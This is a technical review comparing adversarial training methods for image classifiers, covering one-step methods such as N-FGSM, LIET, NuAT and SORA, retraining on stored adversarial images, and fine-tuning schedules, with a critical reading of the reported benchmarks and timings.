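N-FGSM, GradAlign and the other repairs for one-step training come from different groups, who tested them with different networks and schedules. The gains they report are often small. Tong et al. (2024), in *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, claim improvements of 1.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on Tiny-ImageNet under 10-step PGD. The set-up alone can make a bigger difference. *SORA*, which follows the training set-up of Wong and colleagues, reports 44.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with N-FGSM. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured 47.8% for the same method and type of network. For GradAlign, the two figures are 42.5% and 48.0%.

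Pan and Yao therefore rewrote 21 training methods in a single code base and trained a ResNet-18 with each under the same conditions. Training lasts 100 epochs, with batches of 128 images and a learning rate that peaks at 0.1. The images are randomly cropped and mirrored. No method may use synthetic or other outside data, which the leading networks on RobustBench use in huge amounts. Each method gets three runs with different random seeds.

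Every method is also supposed to use weight averaging with $\tau = 0.9995$ and label smoothing, which moves 40% of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly. After training, Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint that did best under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images.

They test this checkpoint with PGD of 10, 20 and 50 steps, with AutoAttack, and with the CR Attack, a newer method that Pan helped develop. On CIFAR-10, the CR Attack agreed with AutoAttack to within 0.2 points for every method but one. The paper doesn't give the perturbation limit, but Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, later ran the released code and gave the limit as 8.

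### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy in percent and training time in seconds for seven of the methods. The spread is the standard deviation of the AutoAttack result over three runs.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Spread | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 0.41 | 1,941 |
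| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 0.15 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 0.18 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 0.15 | 7,027 |

Under AutoAttack, the best one-step methods, NuAT and LIET, come within half a point of the best PGD training result and take about 40% as long. Evaluating with 50-step PGD instead would put LIET ahead, at 56.0% against 54.2% for PGD training with weight averaging.

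Plain FGSM reaches 37%, although catastrophic overfitting normally reduces its robust accuracy to zero. This is because the benchmark uses held-out images to select a checkpoint, and the selected one comes from before the collapse. The low clean accuracy is also consistent with an early checkpoint, and Wong and colleagues' early-stopped FGSM run had similar results.

GradAlign took 5,612 seconds, almost three times as long as N-FGSM, and was hardly more robust. The fastest method, FGSM-RS-CS, reached 48.6% in 1,824 seconds. It combines the random start with a constraint from *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (Zhao et al., 2023) that limits how much the loss may change from one epoch to the next. It finished sooner than plain FGSM even though it does more computation, so time differences of 10% mean little.

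### How NuAT and LIET work

NuAT, short for nuclear-norm adversarial training, teaches the network the correct class on clean images only. A penalty then makes the scores for the adversarial images match:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(z_c, y) + \lambda\,\|Z_a - Z_c\|_*$$

The notation is the same as in Pan's weight-reset method, which also penalizes the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The attack takes one step from a random point to increase this whole expression, so it targets changes in the scores as well as errors.

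The nuclear norm depends on how the differences are distributed as well as on their size. Let $s$ be the square root of the sum of all squared differences. If every image's scores shift in the same direction, the norm equals $s$. If the shifts spread evenly over $r$ independent directions, it equals $\sqrt{r}\,s$. The factor $\sqrt{r}$ can't exceed 3.2 with ten classes, but it can reach 10 with 100 classes. *SORA* found that the usual weight, $\lambda = 4$, works for about ten classes but makes training collapse when there are many more, and the larger factor may be one reason. Its experiments use $\lambda = 1$ for the larger datasets.

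LIET stands for label information elimination, and its aim is to remove label information during training. The concern is presumably label leaking. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, LIET shares two ingredients with the other strong one-step methods. The attack starts somewhere other than the clean image, and a consistency term penalizes the network for changing its output between the starting point and the adversarial image. LIET measures this change with a Jensen–Shannon divergence. For class probabilities $p$ at the starting point and $q$ at the adversarial image, the standard form is

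$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac12 \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac12 \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}.$$

This term is zero when the two outputs agree and never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It doesn't include the true label, so a network can't lower it by extracting the label from the perturbation.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

For Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao used PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that orders the layers in each block differently. Accuracy is in percent.

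| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.5 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 14.9 |
| FGSM with random start | 49.0 | 21.4 | 43.9 | 16.3 |
| N-FGSM | 53.2 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| LIET | 50.5 | 26.6 | 44.8 | 19.9 |
| NuAT | 52.6 | 14.4 | 26.6 | 10.2 |
| PGD | 59.1 | 21.4 | 51.4 | 17.0 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.6 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 19.8 |

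LIET matches the robustness of PGD with weight averaging on both datasets, and its 0.1-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs. But its clean accuracy is 7.2 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information gathered earlier in training, balances clean and robust accuracy better, with 56.6% clean and 26.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. However, storing that information takes a lot of memory. FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET.

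Pan and Yao write that the ranking of methods stays broadly the same across the three datasets, but NuAT comes second on CIFAR-10 and last on the other two. The weight of its penalty may explain this, at least on CIFAR-100. In *SORA*'s experiments, NuAT with $\lambda = 1$ reached 22.2% on CIFAR-100, more than any other one-step method on the same network and 0.7 points less than PGD with ten steps. Pan and Yao standardized the settings that all methods share but don't explain how they chose the settings specific to each method, and a poor choice can make a method look worse than it is. On Tiny-ImageNet, though, NuAT did badly in both studies.

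### Six points from weight averaging

PGD training is more robust with weight averaging than without it, by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The best one-step method is within 0.4 points of averaged PGD on all three datasets. Weight averaging therefore matters far more than whether the attack takes one step or several, at least when the one-step method is a good one.

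But according to the protocol's description, weight averaging applied to every method, so there should be no entry for PGD without it. Judging by memory use, plain PGD probably ran without the second copy of the weights that averaging needs, and the one-step methods probably ran with it. Plain PGD used 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while averaged PGD, plain FGSM and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB. The gap between the two PGD entries is similar on the other datasets.

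If so, only averaged PGD allows a fair comparison. The claim that one-step methods "can match or surpass PGD-AT robustness" easily holds against plain PGD, which even N-FGSM beats by 3.4 points. Against averaged PGD, the evidence supports near parity on small images.

The 6.2 points may also overstate the effect of averaging. Plain PGD scored only 48.4% under 10-step PGD, although Rice and colleagues had reached 53.1% with an 18-layer ResNet and early stopping. In *SORA*, whose description mentions no averaging, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached 46.5% under AutoAttack, 2.1 points more than the benchmark's plain PGD. High clean accuracy together with low robust accuracy is typical of robust overfitting, although choosing a checkpoint on held-out images should have limited it. Averaging may thus have gained more here because the plain PGD run was unusually weak. It is also unclear whether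 plain PGD used label smoothing. If it did not, the 6.2 points measure the combined effect of averaging and label smoothing.

Pan and Yao don't state how many steps their PGD training takes either, but a rough estimate is possible because PGD took 3.5 times as long as FGSM. PGD used about seven steps if each attack step adds three quarters of the ordinary training time, as it did for Shafahi and colleagues, and eight or nine if each adds half. Ten steps are possible, but two or three are not, so PGD was not at an obvious disadvantage.

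### Collapses that the checkpoint hides

Selecting the best checkpoint scores each method as if training had stopped in time. This is reasonable for someone who will monitor training in the same way, but it makes unstable methods look stable. When Mehouachi and Jabari trained their own one-step method on CIFAR-100 with the benchmark's code, it collapsed late in training. Its score of 24.3% does not reflect the collapse, because the selected checkpoint came before it.

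An early collapse lowers the score more. Mehouachi and Jabari also ran FGSM with a noisy start and a consistency term. Two runs averaged 49.3% under AutoAttack. In the third, accuracy on the held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, and the best earlier checkpoint reached only 39.2%, which produced a spread of 5.9 points across the three runs. FGSM with a random start has nearly the same spread in Pan and Yao's results, which would fit two runs at about 46% and one at about 37%.

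The selection test, 10-step PGD, can overestimate a network's robustness. ELLE, a method that penalizes departures of the loss from a straight line, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 25.3 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. In the 3% run, the test probably selected a network with gradient masking. Selecting checkpoints with a stronger attack would help but take longer.

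Pan and Yao call weight averaging and label smoothing "orthogonal improvements" that favour no method, but this is an assumption. Averaging helps only while the average stays robust, and Pan's later work found that this differs between training methods. Label smoothing of 40% is also strong enough to change the networks' confidence, and methods that penalize changes in the scores may react differently to it. A comparison with *SORA* is somewhat reassuring. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, N-FGSM trails PGD training by 2.5 points in *SORA* and averaged PGD by 2.7 points in the benchmark, even though both methods score about 4 points higher in the benchmark.

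### A p-norm version of FGSM

The method that Mehouachi and Jabari tested gives up FGSM's equal step for every pixel value. They replace the limit on each pixel with a limit on the p-norm of the whole perturbation, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$. With $g$ for the gradient, the best single step is then

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

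As $p$ grows without bound, $q$ approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the formula becomes FGSM. With $p = 2$, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. For example, if two pixel values have gradients of 1 and 0.01 and the limit is 8, FGSM moves both by 8. With $p = 4$, the first moves by almost exactly 8 and the second by 1.7. With $p = 2$, the second moves by only 0.08.

No fixed $p$ worked well everywhere. In tests on a wide network, values of 32 and above eventually led to a collapse on CIFAR-10, while values of 2 and 4 were stable but gave poor robustness. The method therefore chooses $p$ for each image, using the participation ratio

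$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,$$

a measure of how many pixel values contribute to the gradient. If $k$ of them have gradients of equal size and the rest have none, the ratio is $k$. When the ratio is low, the gradient depends on a few pixels and the method lowers $p$. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that collapse happens when such concentrated gradients meet an attack that moves all pixels alike, and the ratio did drop sharply when their networks collapsed. That doesn't establish which causes which. The p-norm step is also shorter. For $p = 32$ and a CIFAR-10 image it is at most 78% as long as an FGSM step, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that a slightly shorter FGSM step delays the collapse.

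In its original paper, which trained a wide network for 30 epochs, the adaptive method scored 51.3% on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 49.5% for N-FGSM. Under the benchmark's protocol, it did worse than N-FGSM both under AutoAttack, where it scored 46.8%, 1.0 point lower, and under 50-step PGD. Training took only 2% longer than with plain FGSM and didn't collapse in any of the three CIFAR-10 runs.

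Adding a noisy start and a consistency term raised the result to 49.6%, close to LIET and NuAT, and increased the time to 1.42 times that of FGSM. Ordinary FGSM with the same additions did nearly as well in the two runs that did not fail. So most of the gain in robustness comes from the additions, while the p-norm step seems to add about 3 points of clean accuracy and improve stability, though three runs are few for judging stability.

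### SORA, and what happens beyond the benchmark's images

*SORA* introduces another one-step method, which adapts the step length. The motivation was a test of a collapsed network against FGSM steps of many lengths. The network had been trained with steps of 8, and its accuracy was high for a step of 6 but dropped sharply for a step of 2, so it had adapted to particular distances from the image.

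To find a better length, SORA treats the loss as a parabola along the attack's direction $p = \operatorname{sign}(g)$. One gradient, $g$, is available from the attack. A second, $g'$, is available at the altered image, because back-propagation for the weight update passes through the network there anyway. If the attack took a step of $\alpha$, the top of the parabola lies at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \dfrac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}.$$

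With the curved one-pixel loss $L(d) = 29 - (d-3)^2$, the gradient is 6 at the start and −10 after a step of 8. The formula gives $8 / (1 + 10/6) = 3$, the exact location of the maximum, so it can find the right step length even from a step that badly overshoots.

SORA makes several approximations in training. It applies the estimate to the next batch, smooths the fraction in the denominator over many batches, and replaces the numerator with a constant of about 5. It caps $\alpha^*$ at 16, then moves each pixel value from a random starting point by a random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$. The method needs no more passes than FGSM. The cosine between the two gradients can also serve as an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

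On CIFAR-10, SORA rarely adapts its step, which stays at its maximum for nearly all of training. Its results are therefore almost the same as those of N-FGSM. On a ResNet-18, both reach 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and SORA's clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher.

The methods differed much more on medical images. PathMNIST contains small microscope images of tissue, whose classes look more alike than those of CIFAR-10. N-FGSM, which had never collapsed in the CIFAR-10 tests, reached only 1.9% there under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18, while SORA reached 35.5% and ELLE 34.6%. Without the adaptive step size, SORA's accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. SORA had some advantage because its settings were chosen with limited tuning on PathMNIST, but the search also found no settings that worked on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10 for the older methods.

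Some one-step methods failed with larger networks even on CIFAR-10. With a WideResNet-28, the random start ended at 0% robust accuracy and NuAT at 7.1%, while N-FGSM kept 45.3% and SORA 45.0%. SORA isn't always the best one-step method, since N-FGSM was 2.3 points more robust on Tiny-ImageNet with the same type of network.

Ten-step PGD training reached 50.7% on PathMNIST with the PreActResNet-18, 15 points more than SORA, so the near parity between one-step and iterative training in the benchmark doesn't extend to these images. Even two-step PGD, at 40.8%, was more robust than every one-step method, and it needed only three forward and backward passes per batch, compared with two for the one-step methods.

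## Retraining a finished network on a stored set of adversarial images

The one-step and iterative methods compared so far attack the network again at every update. If the network is already trained, it is simpler to attack it once, add the altered images to the training set and train it again. The retrained network usually classifies the stored images very well, but new attacks often still fool it easily.

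### Why stored images go out of date

The simplest form of retraining works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, which gives the weights $\theta_0$.
2. Attack every training image with $\theta_0$ fixed, and store the altered images with their correct labels.
3. Add them to the training set and train again, starting either from $\theta_0$ or from random weights. This gives new weights, $\theta_1$.
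4. An attacker now computes gradients with $\theta_1$ and makes new adversarial examples.

For the stored images, step 3 minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta_0,\, y)\big], \qquad \delta_0 \approx \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_0,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Unlike in the min-max formula, the perturbation depends only on $\theta_0$ and never changes, so the stored images are just more training images.

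Suppose, for example, that a network computes the score $3a - b$ from two pixel values $a$ and $b$, and classifies the image as a cat if the score is positive. A cat image with $a = b = 4$ scores 8. If each value may change by up to 3, the worst change lowers $a$ to 1 and raises $b$ to 7, which gives a score of −4. Retraining on the clean image and this stored adversarial image could produce either of the two new formulas in the table.

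| Score | Clean image (4, 4) | Stored image (1, 7) | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3a - b$ (old) | 8 | −4 | −4 |
| $a + b$ | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| $3b - a$ | 8 | 20 | −4 |

Both new formulas classify the two training images correctly, but only $a + b$ withstands a new attack. The formula $3b - a$ has the old weakness with the pixels swapped, so changing the image to (7, 1) fools it. The training loss doesn't show this weakness and is even lower for $3b - a$ than for $a + b$. If the training program had run a new attack at the next update, it would have found (7, 1) and trained on it.

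Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared training on stored and fresh PGD examples, although they used census records, not images. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attack could change six numerical entries, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Under this attack, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 64.1% without a defence, 71.9% after training on fresh examples and 29.6% after training on stored ones. Training on stored examples was therefore worse than using no defence, and worse than guessing, which gives 50%.

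Label leaking is a likely reason. In logistic regression, the attack pushes all records of one class in one direction and all records of the other class in the opposite direction. The perturbation in a stored record therefore reveals the record's correct class, and a classifier that learns to rely on it will fail when a fresh attack adds the perturbation associated with the wrong class. A convolutional network has a different gradient for every image, so label leaking may do less damage there.

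### Four attacks on retrained networks

Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, retrained convolutional networks this way and then attacked them again. They used VGG16, a plain 16-layer network with 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet with 72.4% clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. They kept all the original training images and added up to one adversarial image for each.

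They tested four attacks, with a separate retraining for each:

- The Carlini-Wagner attack uses numerical optimization to look for a small perturbation, measured by its Euclidean length, that makes the network choose the class it had considered least likely.
- DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary, repeating this until the decision changes.
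- FGSM took a step of 0.07, which is about 18 on the scale from 0 to 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.
- For the fourth attack, a second neural network generated one pattern, with a limit of 10, to add to every image.

The table shows the results with one stored adversarial image per training image. The fooling rate is the percentage of images on which the attack succeeds. The middle column gives accuracy on test images altered before the retraining.

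| Data and attack | Fooling rate before | Accuracy on old altered images | Fooling rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 90.8 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99 | 90.1 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 92.8 | 90.2 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-10, generated pattern | 82 | 91.1 | 13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 99 | 70 | 99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DeepFool | 99 | 71 | 99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM | 98 | 69.2 | 48.1 |
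| Tiny-ImageNet, generated pattern | 92 | 66 | 22 |

The retrained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 90.8% of the Carlini-Wagner images made against its old weights. It had not trained on those images, so it had learned something general about perturbations made against those weights. But a new Carlini-Wagner attack on the retrained network still succeeded on 99% of images. Testing only on the old images would therefore have wrongly suggested that the defence worked.

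The fresh attacks' 99% success rate is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that works, and Thakur and colleagues give no upper limit on its size for either attack. Attacks of this kind can succeed on nearly every image, even against a robust network, by making larger changes. Comparing the size of the changes before and after retraining would have shown whether the attacks had become harder, but the results include only success rates.

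FGSM did have a fixed step, and its fooling rate roughly halved on both datasets. This is still weak evidence of robustness, because Thakur and colleagues didn't test the FGSM-retrained networks with an iterative attack, which can succeed where FGSM fails. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of stored images from 9,000 to 50,000 lowered the fooling rate only from 47.8% to 44.7%.

The generated pattern had the lowest fooling rate after retraining, but the paper doesn't say whether the generator was trained again on the new weights. After retraining on 9,000 stored images, the network misclassified 13.4% of the old altered images and 9.5% of the clean ones, while the second attack had a fooling rate of 26%. When an attack changes a decision, the network must be wrong on either the clean image or the altered one, so the old pattern's fooling rate could be at most the sum of the two error rates,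 22.9%. If both tests used the same images, the second attack must therefore have used a different pattern. That pattern could still have come from the old generator with a new random input, which would make the test too easy.

It is also unclear whether retraining began from the old weights or from random ones, because the paper describes it only as training the classifier again. Starting from the old weights would make the method a form of fine-tuning. If the weights were random, the stored images were examples made against another network, like part of each batch in ensemble adversarial training. The method has the same basic weakness in both cases, because the attacker can use the new weights.

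Transferred attacks don't need continuous access to a network's gradients, and Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether retraining helps against them. They are therefore too optimistic in concluding that retraining is an easy defence in practice, because attackers seldom have such access.

### Repeated retraining against universal perturbations

One remedy for outdated images is to attack the retrained network, retrain it again, and repeat this several times. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, did this with universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a network on most images when added to them, like the generated pattern in the 2020 study. An attacker who has one needs no further computation to attack a new patient's scan.

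To find such a pattern, the attack goes through the training images in random order and adds the current pattern to each. If the network's decision doesn't change, the attack computes a gradient step for that image and adds the step to the pattern only if this changes the decision. Whenever the pattern exceeds its limit, the attack scales it back.

Hirano and colleagues used Inception v3 networks that had learned from ImageNet and then from medical images. The limit was a Euclidean length of 4% of an average image's length for skin lesions and chest X-rays, and 6% for retinal scans. Each round of retraining had four steps:

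1. Make ten patterns against the current weights.
2. Add a randomly chosen one of the ten to each image in a random half of the training set, and leave the other half clean.
3. Fine-tune the network on this set for five epochs.
4. Make a new pattern against the new weights, and measure the fooling rate on test images.

The altered images are stored for five epochs and then replaced. Every test uses a pattern made against the new weights, so the results measure how well a new attack of this kind works. The table gives the fooling rate, which here is the percentage of images whose classification changes.

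| Images | Classes | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 4 | 70.2 | 13.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 81.7 | 46.7 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 92.2 | 82.1 |

Accuracy on clean test images stayed about the same. The retinal network improved the most, but new patterns still made it misclassify about 40% of healthy retinas. Healthy retinas make up a quarter of the test set, so these errors account for about 10 of the remaining 13 points.

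The lower fooling rate on chest X-rays mostly does not reflect greater robustness. Only half of the test images show pneumonia, so a pattern that makes the network classify every image as normal has a fooling rate of about 50%. After the fifth round, the network classified most attacked images as normal. The attack no longer changed normal to pneumonia as well as pneumonia to normal, but it still made the network miss most cases of pneumonia.

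Retraining seems to have replaced one weakness of the skin-lesion network with another. New patterns made it classify most images as actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch) after the third round, as benign keratosis after the fourth and as melanoma after the fifth. This is consistent with each retraining blocking only the latest patterns, and 25 epochs of retraining lowered the fooling rate by just 10 percentage points.

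Retraining worked better against targeted patterns, which are designed to make the network choose one particular class. The share of attacked images assigned to the target class fell from about 95% to about 25% for retinal scans and about 50% for chest X-rays, the same as without an attack. For skin lesions, it fell from about 95% to 30%, compared with 10% without an attack. But the targeted patterns for skin lesions and X-rays were only half as large as the untargeted ones, which also made them easier to resist.

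An earlier study, *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020), applied the same five-round procedure to COVID-Net, a published network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Each pixel could change by at most 2% of the average image's largest pixel value, or about 4.7 on the scale from 0 to 255. The fooling rate fell from 87.4% to 22.1% after retraining. This rate counts every wrong answer, including those the network would have given without an attack, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures.

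The retrained network made about 51 errors on the 231 test images, and 45 of these were on pneumonia images. It still misclassified 45% of that class. With so few test images, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the large drop in the fooling rate is not due to chance.

Universal patterns may be easier to train against than ordinary adversarial examples. Each has to work on thousands of images, so fewer are possible, and ten stored patterns may cover many of those an attacker could find. This would fit the low fooling rates that Thakur and colleagues measured for the generated pattern. It also means that resistance to universal patterns is little evidence of resistance to attacks such as PGD, which compute a separate perturbation for each image. Neither medical study tested the retrained networks with such an attack.

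### When the test uses the stored images

The studies above at least attacked the networks again after retraining, a step missing from PyImageSearch's 2021 tutorial *Defending against adversarial image attacks with Keras and TensorFlow*. The tutorial trains a small convolutional network on MNIST to a clean accuracy of 98.9%. It then alters all 10,000 test images with FGSM, using a step of a tenth of the pixel range, which lowers accuracy to 1.7%. After fine-tuning the network on these altered images for ten epochs, it reports 99.1% accuracy on the same images.

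That figure measures how well the network has learned its own training images, and it would have been almost as high if the network had memorized them. The 98.4% accuracy on clean test images is also unreliable, because the network had just trained on slightly altered copies of those images with their correct labels. PyImageSearch still tells readers that they have "successfully defended against them", but it warns that this kind of fine-tuning tends to be less robust than making new examples for every batch.

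The sequel, PyImageSearch's *Mixing normal images and adversarial images when training CNNs*, corrects the problem in training. It fine-tunes on batches of training images, half of them clean and half altered with FGSM using the current weights. But the final test still uses images altered with the weights from before fine-tuning, and accuracy on them rises from 1.9% to 96.4%. PyImageSearch attributes the drop from the first tutorial's 99.1% to the clean images in the batches. A simpler explanation is that the network had not trained on the test images this time. Neither tutorial measures accuracy on adversarial images made with the fine-tuned weights, which would take only one more call to the function that makes them.

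Generating adversarial images during training is the better method, but it is slower in the tutorials than it has to be. A batch of 64 takes about 155 milliseconds, compared with 12 for stored images. Attacking half the images with one gradient step should add only about 50% to the computation. Most of the extra time probably comes from the code, which attacks the images one at a time instead of all together.

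The same kind of test still appears in published research. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* (2025) adds FGSM images to its dataset, retrains a ResNet-18 and presents a test accuracy of about 99% as proof of robustness. It reports no new attack on the retrained network. The paper also states that nobody had tested COVID-19 classifiers with adversarial examples, but Hirano and colleagues had done so five years earlier, and they attacked their network again after every round of retraining.

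## Fine-tuning a naturally trained network on the same task

Stored adversarial images go out of date because retraining changes the weights. Fine-tuning on fresh examples avoids this, and it still takes little compute if a few epochs are enough. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, proposed training a network naturally and then fine-tuning it on PGD examples for ten epochs. They reported that this took about a tenth of the time of PGD training from scratch and gave better networks. Anyone who already has the naturally trained network does save time, but the paper's comparison exaggerates the gain in robustness and leaves out part of the training time.

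### A learning rate that rises slowly and falls fast

Jeddi and colleagues wanted to limit robust overfitting. They argue that CIFAR-10 has too few images for a network to learn the complicated decision boundary that PGD training requires. They think a network that trains for long periods at the same learning rate therefore fits the permitted perturbations of its training images and gets worse on new images.

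To test this, they fine-tuned the same naturally trained 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in six runs, halving the learning rate every 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 epochs. With longer intervals between halvings, accuracy under PGD rose on the training images but fell on the test images, and clean accuracy also fell.

The experiment changes the amount of training along with the length of the stretches. If the first rate is $\eta$ and it halves every $i$ epochs, the rates of all epochs add up to at most

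$$i\eta\,\big(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\big) = 2i\eta.$$

A run that halves the learning rate every epoch gets about as much training as two epochs at the initial rate, however long it lasts. After ten epochs, the rate is about a thousandth of its initial value and the weights hardly change. Fast decay therefore works much like the early stopping that Rice and colleagues used.

In a later workshop version, Jeddi and colleagues wrote their fine-tuning schedule as a formula for the learning rate in epoch $e$:

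$$\text{rate}(e) = \begin{cases} 0.0001\,e & \text{for } 1 \le e \le 5 \\ 0.0005 / 2^{\,e-5} & \text{for } 6 \le e \le 10 \end{cases}$$

The learning rate rises to 0.0005 over five epochs and then halves five times, ending near 0.000016. The slow start is meant to let the network learn from adversarial examples without forgetting what it learned from clean images. The fast decay lets the weights settle before the network can overfit. These rates are for Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, so they are not comparable with the rate of 0.1 that is common in training from scratch.

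### Higher clean accuracy, mixed robustness

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers and ten times the basic number of filters) on clean images for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a publicly available ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent. The PGD test uses a limit of 8 for the two CIFAR datasets and 2 for ImageNet.

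| Data | Training | Network | Clean | PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD from scratch | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10 | fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.15 | 51.7 | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD from scratch | WideResNet-28-10 | 62 | 20.5 | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100 | free | WideResNet-32-10 | 62.13 | 25.88 | 780 min |
| CIFAR-100 | fine-tuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.15 | 23.29 | 486 min |
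| ImageNet | PGD from scratch | ResNet-50 | 68.0 | 45.0 | about 280 h |
| ImageNet | free | ResNet-50 | 64.5 | 43.5 | 52 h |
| ImageNet | one step, random start | ResNet-50 | 61.0 | 43.5 | 12 h |
| ImageNet | fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 43.0 | 32 h |

The fine-tuned networks had the highest clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, free training gave 2.6 points higher robust accuracy. Fine-tuning at a limit of 10 instead of 8 closed most of that gap, reaching 25.12%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned network was the least robust in the comparison, despite the claim in the abstract that accuracy and robustness improved on all three datasets.

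Even on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning was only slightly ahead of ATTA, which begins each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation. ATTA reached 50.96% robust accuracy in 134 minutes on a slightly deeper network. This was 0.7 points lower than the fine-tuned network, and its accuracy on clean images was 2.4 points lower.

### What the 486 minutes leave out

Jeddi and colleagues don't say whether their times include natural training, but their figures show that they don't. They put natural training of the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 at about 750 minutes, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of images of the same size, so a total of 486 minutes is too short to include it. They also report 486 minutes for a network that learned from 500,000 additional images before fine-tuning, even though it must have taken longer to train.

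Including natural training, the total time is about 1,236 minutes. The speedup over PGD training from scratch then falls from 11 times to 4.4 times on CIFAR-10, and from 10 times to 4 times on CIFAR-100. Jeddi and colleagues also describe fine-tuning as about twice as fast as free training, which took 780 minutes, but with natural training included it takes about 1.6 times as long.

Their table doesn't give the time for natural training on ImageNet, but it can be roughly estimated from the 52 hours for free training. That figure comes from Wong and colleagues, who timed 92 epochs at 34 minutes each. An epoch of free training takes about as long as an ordinary one, so natural training of similar length would add around 50 hours to the 32. The speedup would then be a little over 3 times instead of 9. But anyone can download a naturally trained ResNet-50, so 32 hours is the relevant figure for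 most people.

The general comparison is simple. Suppose natural training takes $N$ epochs, fine-tuning takes $F$ epochs, and the attack takes $K$ steps. Training from scratch for $E$ epochs costs the same in total when

$$E(K+1) = N + F(K+1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = F + \frac{N}{K+1}.$$

With $N = 200$, $F = 10$ and PGD-7, this gives 35 epochs. A shorter run from scratch takes less computation than natural training followed by fine-tuning. Such runs are realistic with the rising and falling learning rate that Wong and colleagues used. Natural training makes up a smaller share of the total computation if one network serves as the starting point for several robust ones, for instance at different perturbation limits.

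The number of attack steps used in fine-tuning is also missing from the description. One epoch of fine-tuning took 48.6 minutes, 13 times as long as a natural epoch (about 3.75 minutes). If both ran on the same hardware, that ratio suggests about 12 steps by the $K+1$ formula, or 16 if each step adds three quarters of the time of a natural epoch.

### Stronger baselines from scratch

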